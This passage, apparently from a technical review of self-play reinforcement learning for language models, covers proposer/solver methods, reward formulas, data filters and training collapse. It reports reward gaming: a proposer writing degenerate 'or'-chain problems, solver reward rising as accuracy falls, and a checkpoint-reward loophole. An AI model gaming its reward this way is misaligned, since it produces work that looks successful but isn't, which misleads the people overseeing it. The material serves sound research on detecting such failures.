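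Three rounds raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6% to 49.1%. Most of the improvement came in the first round, which took the score to 48.1%, and the next two rounds added about half a point each. Judged against a stronger model's answers, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Harder questions make the solver's vote less reliable, as the five-vote calculation in the previous section would predict, so the reward becomes less accurate as the challenger gets better at writing them. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes R-Zero's gains as marginal and notes that its performance declines after further rounds.

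Kuba and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play*, treated the two roles as opponents. The solver tries to maximise its reward R, and the challenger tries to write questions q that make it as small as possible:

minimum over the challenger, maximum over the solver, of E[ R(q, answer) ]

A challenger with this objective does best by asking questions that no one can answer well, and it can easily do that by writing nonsense. The full version of the method therefore asks the model to rate the quality of each exchange and adds the rating to the rewards of both roles. Both roles then gain from a sensible question and a good answer, so the game is no longer purely competitive. The method improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at following instructions without any training prompts. It still needed a separate reward model, trained on preferences, to score the answers, so it depended on human judgement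 through that model.

A model can also train without written questions. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) had a model play simple games against itself, including tic-tac-toe, a small version of poker and a negotiation game. People wrote the rules, which determine the result of every game exactly. Training on the games raised the model's scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests. As with AlphaGo Zero, the opponent improves along with the model, but the rules stay the same, so the model only meets the kinds of problems they allow.

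### How the reward ranks tasks by difficulty

The formula for the proposer's reward determines what level of difficulty the proposer aims for. Suppose the solver attempts three tasks eight times each, and succeeds once on the first, four times on the second and seven times on the third.

| Proposer's reward | p = 1/8 | p = 4/8 | p = 7/8 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p, with 0 at the extremes (Absolute Zero Reasoner) | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | The hardest tasks that the solver sometimes solves |
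| p(1 − p) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 | Even chances, with a gradual decline on both sides |
| 1 − 2 × the distance of p from 1/2 (R-Zero) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | Even chances, with a steady decline on both sides |

Normalising these rewards across the three tasks, as GRPO does within a group, shows how each formula would change the proposer. Under the first formula, the advantages are about +1.2, 0 and −1.2, so the proposer writes more tasks like the hardest one. The other two formulas both give −0.7, +1.4 and −0.7. They have the same effect here because normalisation removes the difference in scale between a maximum of 0.25 and a maximum of 1. They differ for tasks in between. At p = 2/8, p(1 − p) gives 75% of its maximum reward, while R-Zero's formula gives 50%.

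A statistical reason to use p(1 − p) is that it is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its square root, the standard deviation, sets the strength of a GRPO update. A proposer that maximises p(1 − p) therefore writes the tasks that give the solver the strongest signal, though these are not necessarily the tasks from which the solver learns the most useful things.

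Measuring p with only a few attempts changes what the first formula rewards. If a task's true solve rate is p, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the proposer then gets nothing. Its expected reward is therefore:

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

The expected reward is largest when the true solve rate, p, is about 26%. A task with a true solve rate of 1% has an expected reward of just 0.07, because the solver will rarely succeed even once. With 64 attempts, the solve rate that maximizes the expected reward would fall to about 6%. Raising the number of attempts to estimate the solve rate more accurately therefore also makes the tasks harder.

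Whether to favour hard tasks depends on how the answers are checked. An interpreter gives the correct answer however difficult the program is, so a low solve rate means that the solver finds the task hard. When the label comes from a vote among the solver's own answers, low agreement can also mean that the question is ambiguous or the label is wrong, so tasks in the middle of the range are safer. Even there, p measures agreement rather than correctness, so R-Zero's challenger receives the full reward if half of the solver's answers share the same mistake.

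The proposer's reward doesn't have to use the solve rate directly. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained one model to turn practical problems, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, into equations that standard optimisation software can solve. The proposer writes a description, the equations and the code, and the solver sees only the description. The proposer's reward is a product of three factors:

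reward = validity × correct code × structure

Validity is 0 unless the software finds a best solution to the equations. The second factor lowers the reward if the proposer's code does not reproduce that solution. The structure score rises with the number of variables in use and the number of constraints that affect each other, up to a target taken from problems of medium difficulty for the current solver. Difficulty therefore still guides the proposer, but through the structure of the problems. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, this reward worked better than one based on the solve rate. But it requires people to know what makes a problem in their field instructive. The software also checks the equations but not the description, so a description that leaves out a constraint could receive a wrong label.

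### Tasks for agents that use tools

An agent's task needs more than a question and an answer. It has to be possible in the environment as it stands, and the loop needs a way to recognise success after many steps. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, had a model explore a set of tools and then write an instruction together with a program that tests whether an agent has carried it out. The model also wrote an example solution, which the test had to accept, and some failed attempts, which it had to reject. These examples guard against tests that pass everything or nothing, although the same model wrote all the parts and could misunderstand the task consistently. An agent then trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. (Acikgoz and colleagues describe the method as training only the task writer, but other accounts agree that the task writer stays fixed.)

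Tool-R0 trains both roles to choose the right tool and fill in its settings. Users set D in outline by choosing the mix of domains in advance, and the model supplies the details. A company that wants a reliable travel assistant, for example, can give travel more weight. In the experiments, Acikgoz and colleagues gave equal weight to 32 domains, including finance, healthcare, travel and weather. For each task, the system draws a domain, the number of tools on offer and the number of calls the answer needs, and puts them in the generator's prompt. A model asked only for variety tends to repeat a few familiar patterns.

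The generator writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct call. Part of its reward comes from simple rules. The tool in the answer must be on the menu, every required setting must be present, and each value must appear in the request. If the answer books a flight for 3 May, the request has to mention that date. Another part of the reward depends on difficulty. The generator earns the full amount when the solver succeeds between 25% and 75% of the time, and gradually less outside that band, with 0.58 at a solve rate of 1/8 or 7/8. The band is wide to allow for the error in measuring a solve rate from eight attempts. The solver also rates whether the answer makes sense for the request.

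Training alternates between the generator and the solver for three rounds. In each round, the generator trains first and then writes 10,000 tasks, and the solver trains on the 2,000 that remain after filtering. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average score on five tool-use benchmarks rose by about 22 points, from 24.9% to 47.3%, as calculated from the five individual scores (the published average is 47.8%). Two 3B models gained only four to five points.

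Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on four existing collections of 4,000 to 210,000 tasks, and the best of these runs averaged 46.1%. They conclude that the model knows best what data it needs, but the individual results give less support for such a general claim. Tool-R0 led on only one of the five benchmarks, by ten points. On each of the other four, training on at least one of the existing collections produced a better score.

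Tool-R0 provides stronger evidence than the Absolute Zero Reasoner that training the task generator matters. Freezing the generator lowered the average score by 6.2 points, and training it without the difficulty reward lowered it by 4.3. The largest loss, 17.4 points, came from having the generator and solver share one set of weights. Acikgoz and colleagues argue that the generator needs to explore while the solver needs to be precise, so their updates interfere. The Absolute Zero Reasoner and the optimisation system both share weights successfully, and Jiang and colleagues consider sharing an advantage because learning to write valid equations also helps the model solve problems. The difference might come from the tasks, the size of the models or the training settings, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of each.

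### Explorer-Zero and partial success

Long tasks are harder both to propose and to solve. A proposer given only a description of a house may generate an impossible task because the description doesn't include what is in the fridge. A solver that completes nine steps out of ten gets a score of zero, the same as one that does nothing. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by having the proposer carry out its own task first, much as Alice did.

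The proposer begins by exploring the environment, then declares what it intends to do and does it. Along the way it can mark subtasks as complete, and the system saves a record of the environment each time. Suppose the proposer finds an apple, washes it and puts it in the fridge. The task becomes "put a clean apple in the fridge", the final state of the house serves as the check, and the saved states serve as checkpoints. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the task. Its reward is:

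1 if the final state matches, otherwise the share of checkpoints reached

Suppose a task has three checkpoints and all four attempts fail, having reached none, one, one and two of them. With a reward only for success, every advantage would be zero. Here the rewards are 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, and the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so the solver learns from the attempt that got furthest. More generally, if failed attempts reach j checkpoints with probability q_j, a group of G failures gives no signal with probability:

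q₀^G + q₁^G + … + q_K^G

For three equally likely outcomes and four attempts, this is 3 × (1/3)⁴, or about 4%, compared with 100% when the reward is all or nothing. The formula has a loophole, because an attempt that reaches every checkpoint and then spoils the final result still gets a reward of 1.

The proposer's reward combines R-Zero's difficulty formula with small bonuses for the number of subtasks and the variety of actions. The subtask bonus could encourage unnecessary subtasks, so Liu and colleagues excluded repeated ones and traced which actions contributed to the final result. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the average number of subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training, and a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the task than in runs without subtasks.

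The table shows success rates in percent. ALFWorld simulates household chores and ScienceWorld simulates simple science experiments, both in text. Liu and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, using a 4B model for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and a 30B model for AppWorld.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
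| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human-made tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

R-Zero was designed for questions with short answers, so Liu and colleagues had to replace its vote on answers with a vote on the final state of the environment. Its result here is therefore weak evidence of how well the original method works.

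Comparisons with simpler versions of the method show that exploration and subtasks both help. When the proposer wrote tasks from only a description of the environment, and the solver's most common final state was used as the label, the ScienceWorld score after training was 4.8%, lower than the untrained model's. Letting the proposer act in the environment before writing tasks raised the score to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%. In AppWorld, subtasks made little difference on simple tasks and helped most on tasks that needed many operations. Adding subtasks changed both the tasks the proposer wrote and the solver's reward, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

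Human-made tasks still gave better results than self-generated ones on all three benchmarks, although the gap was only three points in AppWorld. Using both gave the best results, but those runs also trained for 200 more steps than the runs on human-made tasks alone, which may explain part of their lead. For a developer who already has a small set of good tasks, self-play may be most useful as preparation for training on them.

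Explorer-Zero needs no human-written tasks, but engineers built the simulated houses, laboratories and apps in which the tasks take place, set their starting states and decided which differences between two final states count. The proposer can only combine what these environments contain, so it can propose washing an apple only if someone put one in the kitchen. Tool-R0 is similarly limited to 32 domains, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner to three task types. Some proposers get past this limit by drawing on documents, which introduce subjects that neither the designers nor the model would have thought of.

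## Deciding which generated tasks to train on

A data gate is a rule that determines which generated tasks enter the training pool. For example, the Absolute Zero Reasoner runs every new program twice before training on it, and R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree. A gate has to exclude tasks with no definite answer, tasks that earn the proposer a high reward but teach the solver nothing useful, and tasks that repeat earlier ones. A gate that removes one kind of bad task can let through more of another.

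### Programs without a definite answer

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of the gate and the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in a loop like the Absolute Zero Reasoner's, in which one model writes Python programs with inputs and then predicts what they print. The gate admits a task to the pool only if its program runs and prints the same output on two runs. Without the gate, any response the software can parse enters the pool.

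They also varied the rewards. A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. A self-consistency solver gives 16 answers to each task, and the reward for each answer is the fraction of the 16 that agree with it. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight more attempts, measured against the interpreter's output if the proposer is grounded and against the output the proposer claimed if it is not.

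Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in a small language they designed, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Nothing in the language is random, so the expression MAX(SUB(x, y), 0) always gives 3 when x = 5 and y = 2. The model had not seen the language in pretraining.

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
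| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the model learned in every run with the gate and collapsed in every run without it. The third run is the most surprising, because the model did nearly as well as with full grounding even though neither role's reward used the interpreter's output. The loop still wasn't closed, because outside information entered through the gate, which used the interpreter to select the programs the model trained on.

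Without the gate, a self-consistency solver's reward can rise while its accuracy falls. Suppose 12 of its 16 answers are 0 and the other four are 7, the correct answer. Each wrong answer gets a reward of 12/16 = 0.75 and each correct one gets 4/16 = 0.25, so the update makes the wrong answer more common. The average reward is 0.625 and the accuracy is 0.25, so the gap between them is 0.375. Once all 16 answers are 0, the reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and the gap is 1, and training no longer changes the answer. In both ungated Python runs with this reward, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps. A developer can log the gap whenever an interpreter is available, even if the reward doesn't use it.

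A grounded solver fails on Python for a different reason. Some programs produce different outputs from run to run, for example by printing a set of words in a changing order. The stored output is only one of several possible outputs, so a solver that understands the program perfectly can still receive no reward. As such programs fill the pool, the reward becomes less informative.

In the small language, both ungated runs with a grounded solver stayed near the starting accuracy of 0.53. This limits the conclusion of Pu and colleagues, who argue that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. They explain that the small language makes a separate gate unnecessary because every valid expression has exactly one value. Stability therefore requires tasks with definite answers, and a filter is one way to get them. The test also had only 150 problems, so each score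 has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the ungated run at 0.58 is too close to the gated runs to show that the gate improved learning in this language.

Valid tasks and a sound check don't guarantee stable training either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on a fixed set of programming tasks, with a grader that marked each solution right or wrong. Accuracy rose within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the drop. These runs used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO. When Lin added controls to GRPO, two of three runs did better than ordinary GRPO, but the third collapsed at the end.

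### How strict the gate has to be

To measure the effect of a leaky gate, Pu and colleagues admitted each invalid program with a fixed probability, the leak rate. They used the ungrounded proposer and the self-consistency solver. Raising the leak rate from 0 to 5% widened the training gap from 0.16 to 0.44 but lowered accuracy on new output-prediction problems only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%.

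This collapse did not show in the average score across several kinds of test. At a leak rate of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of about 0.31 but well below the 0.619 reached with the strict gate. A developer who tracked only the average would have seen a disappointing run, but not that the model had lost the skill it was practising.

The share of invalid tasks in the pool depends on both the leak rate and the fraction of the proposer's programs that are invalid. With a 5% leak rate, about 5% of the tasks in the pool are invalid if half of the proposer's programs are, and 31% are invalid if 90% of its programs are. The pool can therefore get worse during training if the proposer starts writing a larger share of invalid programs, even if the leak rate stays the same.

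This feedback may explain why the loop tolerates errors less well than training on fixed tasks does. In Hou's experiment on fixed questions, reversing 10% of the verdicts caused no measurable loss. Pu and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that training on fixed tasks keeps working as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The leaky gate always admits valid programs, so it meets the equivalent condition at every leak rate below 100%, yet the loop collapsed at 40%. Pu and colleagues attribute this to bad tasks changing the proposer as well as the solver, which leads the proposer to write more bad tasks.

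Relaxing the gate later did not help. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept it strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under the strict gate. But the run with a 5% leak from the start reached 0.668, and it is hard to see why a late leak should do more damage than an early one. Chance differences between runs may explain part of the result.

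With the gate off and a self-consistency solver, the Python run with a grounded proposer collapsed faster than the run with an ungrounded one, which Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver's answers on these quickly come to agree, whether or not they are right. This explanation is incomplete, because the gated runs trained only on clean programs and did not collapse. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18 for the ungrounded one. Still, the Python result suggests that improving one part of a loop can speed up a failure elsewhere.

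Even with the strict gate, the loop ran short of new tasks. In the fully grounded run, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new tasks. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored tasks, and stopped improving at about step 440. Late in training with the strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. Leak rates of up to 20% did not raise that share, and Pu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was task difficulty, which no longer suited the solver. They suggest keeping the gate strict and occasionally adding tasks from outside.

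### Questions that no program can check

A question in ordinary language can't be checked by running a program twice. R-Zero instead filters questions by agreement among the solver's answers, but this filter can favor invalid ones. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to judge the validity of 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, it was 27.6%.

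These figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one. The filter discards many clear questions because they are easy for the solver. A question with a missing condition can pass because the solver gives conflicting answers to it, which the filter counts as a sign of suitable difficulty.

The same researchers tested whether invalid questions harm the solver. They built two training sets of 1,273 questions that shared 766 valid ones. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set, and the other set used versions of them that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired while changing their difficulty as little as possible. They conclude from this comparison that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline.

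Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, also ran R-Zero for five rounds but counted far fewer invalid questions, using an older and smaller judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Of the 946 questions that the 4B model's run left in the chosen difficulty range, the judge rated 850 (90%) as well posed but agreed with the stored answer on only 275 (29%). The two studies used different judges and possibly different standards, so neither study gives a firm estimate of how many questions were invalid. Both still suggest that most of the material had either a poor question or a poor answer.

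*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a stricter filter. The generator must solve its own question again, without seeing the notes it used to write the question, and get the same answer. The answer must also stay the same when the question is reworded, because a question whose answer depends on its wording is probably ambiguous. Another filter then removes questions that the solver already answers consistently.

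This catches some ambiguity but misses consistent mistakes. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own filter, which requires the leading answer to be well ahead of the next one.

Some filters check less than their names suggest. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) prompts the model to act as a strict validity filter, but also tells it to accept problems when in doubt and not to solve them. The filter catches template text, stray code and missing answers, but not mathematical errors. To judge a claim that a system "validates" its tasks, a reader needs to see the prompt or code it uses.

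Choosing tasks is harder still for open-ended work. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without an observable measure of success, a proposer can't reliably estimate how difficult its tasks are for the solver. The proposer may alternate between trivial tasks and ones so hard that the reward is mostly noise.

### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but the theorem may still be pointless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Lean, a language in which mathematical statements and proofs are written as code. Lean's compiler checks every step of a proof. The aim was to solve as many of 3,323 fixed target problems as possible, with a proposer writing easier problems for practice.

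Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role called the Guide, which scores each practice problem. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that its developers had already trained extensively on Lean. One round works as follows:

1. For every target that the solver has never solved, the proposer reads the target and writes one related, simpler problem.
2. The solver attempts every target and every practice problem eight times, and the compiler checks the proofs.
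3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the Guide's score.

proposer's reward = (1 − solve rate) × Guide score

Guide score = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

The first factor is 0 if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. Relevance to the target ranges from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions. The Guide score is 0 if complexity is 3 or 4.

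Suppose one practice problem is a useful step towards its target and another is a long chain of loosely related claims joined by "or". The solver proves the useful problem in two of eight attempts and the chain in one of eight. Based on difficulty alone, the reward would be 0.75 for the useful problem and 0.875 for the chain. If the Guide gives the useful problem 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, and finds no unnecessary assumptions, its score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and its reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The chain gets 4 for complexity, so its reward is 0.

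Without the Guide, the proposer learned to write such chains. The share of practice problems whose conclusion contained an "or" rose from under 10%, the level among the targets, to more than 80%, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so the solver may need several attempts to find a part it can prove, and may learn little from doing so. The number of practice problems that the solver could train on went up, yet it solved fewer targets than with the Guide. The length and form of the tasks are therefore better for detecting problems with a proposer than the number of usable tasks.

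Bailey and colleagues compared methods partly by fitting a curve to the share of targets solved so far and estimating where it would level off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the number of attempts generated, R₀ is the share solved at the start of the curve, and A is the curve's ceiling. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply it rises. The estimated ceiling for SGS was 7% higher than for reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

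Most of that gain comes from showing the proposer an unsolved target. With neither a target nor the Guide, the proposer still wrote plenty of hard problems, but the solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. The Guide contributed less. The estimated ceiling was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the ceiling by about 1.1 points, so the 1.6-point difference is not much larger than the uncertainty, although the version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run.

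A simpler way to prevent degenerate problems is to show the proposer the targets but not train it. This worked better than the baseline but worse than training the proposer without the Guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the fixed proposer could write. The solver's training algorithm can also stop a trained proposer from learning. One algorithm made the solver's answers so uniform that it solved most problems either every time or never, so the proposer earned almost no reward.

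After 6.3 million attempts, the 7B model had solved more targets than DeepSeek's 671B version solved with four attempts at each. The smaller model's attempts, including those at practice problems, averaged about 1,900 per target, and it trained on its successes along the way. A target counted as solved if the model had proved it at any point. The result shows that long training on a known set of problems can make up for a large difference in size on that set, but it is weak evidence of which model is better at new theorems.

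SGS solved almost 10% of the 1,346 harder targets, which Bailey and colleagues chose because the baseline had never solved them. But SGS had 8 million attempts, compared with the baseline's 4 million. A second baseline run as long as the first might also have solved some of the targets that SGS solved.

The "self-guided" system also relies on people and other models. Its targets come mostly from mathematics problems that people wrote and software translated into Lean. Two other proving models removed targets that were too easy or false, and GPT-5 mini removed more that looked impossible. The Guide initially produced a readable score only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues first trained it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini. They also set the standard of quality by watching a long test run, noting faults in the generated problems and changing the rubric to penalise them. This uses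 human judgement efficiently, since one rubric scores every later problem, but it protects best against faults that someone has already seen. Because the Guide does not keep learning, Bailey and colleagues expect it to fall short on the hardest problems, where what counts as a useful step changes as the solver improves.

### Old problems in new words

A proposer can also write valid, relevant problems but keep repeating them. R-Zero penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch, using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways a proposer can get around this penalty. It can return to a type of question from an earlier round, because the penalty covers only the current batch. It can also write a new story around a problem that is solved by the same method.

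For example, one question asks how many rabbits are on a farm where the chickens and rabbits have 35 heads and 94 legs in total. Another asks how many cars are in a group of 35 motorcycles and cars with 94 wheels in total. The questions share few words, but both require solving x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, and the answer to both is 12.

R-Diverse compares methods instead of wording. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral names such as x and y, and another model turns the program into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Programs that work in similar ways get similar lists, so the two questions above come out almost the same. R-Diverse stores the lists from all earlier rounds and lowers the proposer's reward by:

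½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

The first term penalises a close match with any single earlier question, and the second penalises questions from well-covered areas. For example, a question whose highest similarity is 0.9 and whose average similarity is 0.35 loses 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, half the maximum difficulty reward. The solver also practises on old questions, which make up 30% of each round's training data, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills as the topics change.

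R-Diverse raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score in every round, from 42.6% to 52.6% after five. R-Zero reached 49.1% after three rounds but fell back to 42.9% after five. With the 8B model, the score rose from 49.2% to 56.5% under R-Diverse and finished at 53.1% under R-Zero. Removing both the penalty based on earlier rounds and the practice on old questions lowered the 4B model's R-Diverse score to 49.6%. Removing the comparison of methods lowered it to 50.5%. The extra penalties did not make the questions too easy or too hard, since each round's target solver still got between 47% and 51% of a sample right.

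GPT-4o judged whether each new question duplicated the most similar earlier one. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over the rounds for R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse. GPT-4o had instructions to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt and to count any shared technique as duplication, so the difference between the methods is more informative than the percentages.

Ordinary measures of variety can miss a loss of variety in the proposer's questions. Dineen and colleagues found that the questions from R-Zero's proposer narrowed within two rounds, while BLEU and a measure of how many questions were new stayed flat. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions fell in the chosen difficulty range. Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary while it writes each batch of questions. The blocked tokens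 change with each batch, so the proposer can't settle on a fixed pattern of words.

Blocking 25% of the tokens raised the 8B model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% with ordinary R-Zero to 43.8%. It lowered the 4B model's average from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%. Dineen and colleagues also trained a fresh 4B model on only the questions whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed. It averaged 41.3% with questions from the vocabulary-dropout run and 38.2% with questions from ordinary R-Zero, so dropout had improved the questions. Although dropout made the questions more varied, it did not stop the proposer's answers from becoming less accurate. With or without it, the share of those answers that were correct fell from between 56% and 81% in the first round to between 32% and 39% in the last.

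R-Diverse may delay decline more than prevent it. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Diverse, R-Zero and several other methods for 15 rounds, and performance rose, levelled off and then declined with each. In a separate R-Zero run, accuracy peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and ended at 28.9%. Reward variance, policy entropy and two measures of word variety showed no sign of the decline beforehand.

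Wang and colleagues propose a different signal. After each round they train a very small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's:

information gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

If the loss is 1.40 per token on the old text and 1.52 on the new, the gain is 0.12, and the new round contains patterns that the small model has not learned. A gain near zero means that the new text is about as easy to predict as the old. In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues stop training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. Across the methods they tested, this raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a point below what they would have got by using the test results to pick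 the best version. The measure can show that a stream of valid tasks has stopped providing new patterns, but it can't show that the tasks are valid, because nonsense is also hard to predict.

### An order of checks for a builder

The order of the checks matters because the solve rate is meaningful only for valid tasks. In Jiang and colleagues' optimisation system, for example, outside software first confirms a problem's solution, and then the solver attempts the problem eight times. The system drops problems the solver got right every time or never, and adds the rest to the pool. The fuller order below also puts checks that need little compute before the solver's attempts, which need the most.

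| Order | Check | How to do it | Warning sign in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Format | Parse the task and reject missing answers or stray text | A rising share of rejected outputs |
| 2 | Validity | Run the program twice; without one, solve the question again from scratch and in other words | Reward rises while accuracy on known answers falls |
| 3 | Repetition | Compare the method of solution with tasks from all earlier rounds | More close matches, even if the wording varies |
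| 4 | Usefulness | Score relevance to an unsolved target and penalise needless complexity | Longer tasks, or one form of statement taking over |
| 5 | Difficulty | Let the solver try eight times and drop tasks with no successes or eight | Few tasks left, or solve rates piling up at 0 and 1 |
| 6 | Progress after each round | Test the practised skill on fixed questions and measure information gain | Falling accuracy, or a gain near zero for two rounds |

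When a model checks the tasks in steps 2 to 4, people still need to read a random sample of those that pass. If 20 out of 100 sampled tasks are invalid, the share among all the tasks that pass is probably between about 12% and 29%, which is precise enough to show that a check is failing. Reading the tasks can also reveal a fault that no existing check looks for, such as the "or" statements that Bailey and colleagues found.

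## Drawing new material from documents, code and the physical world

A proposer that draws only on its own weights can recombine what it has learned, but it can't write questions about facts it never learned. If the solver shares those weights, it also shares the proposer's mistakes. For example, if a model has learned the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, it records that year as the answer when proposing and gives the same year when solving, so the reward reinforces the error. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025) calls these problems information symmetry and hallucination amplification, and argues that they make self-play without outside material level off or collapse.

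Outside material helps with both if the proposer can read it and the solver can't. The proposer can ask about details the solver doesn't remember and take the answers from the source instead of from memory. One model can play both roles if the material appears only in the proposer's prompt.

### Questions from documents

SPICE, a method from Meta, draws on 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half on general subjects. One cycle works as follows:

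1. The system picks a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens.
2. The model, as Challenger, reads the passage, writes a multiple-choice or free-answer question and takes the answer from the text. It has up to 1,024 attempts to produce a question in the right format.
3. The same model, as Reasoner, answers the question eight times without seeing the passage.
4. A program compares each answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
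5. Both roles train, each with its own average reward as the baseline.

The Challenger's reward depends on v, the variance of the eight results, which is p(1 − p) for a solve rate of p:

Challenger's reward = e^(−(v − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

The reward is 1 when four of the eight answers are correct, 0.82 when two are, and 0.37 when only one is. R-Zero's formula also peaks when half are correct but falls faster.

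Liu and colleagues show how the Challenger's questions changed during training. One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. At step 50, the Challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter. At step 480, it used the same passage to generate a question about the distance between an imaginary planet and its star, which is the size of the Sun. The planet's moon is the size of ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers the star. The answer is 374,000 × 1,391,000 ÷ 3,475, or about 149.7 million km, and the closest option is 149.6 million km, the passage's Earth-Sun distance.

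The stored number comes from the passage, but the Challenger made up the question and had to choose a moon distance that gave that number as the answer. SPICE accepts any question that a program can parse, so a mistake in the Challenger's reasoning would pair a real fact with a question that has a different answer.

The table gives average scores, in percent, over 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. The OctoThinker models are versions of Llama with further pretraining. In the "fixed Challenger" runs, an untrained 32B model wrote the questions from the same documents.

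| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero Reasoner | Fixed Challenger | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best with every model. The fixed Challenger also had documents, but it beat both document-free methods only on Qwen3-4B. Documents alone therefore don't guarantee better training, and the Challenger apparently also has to adapt to the Reasoner.

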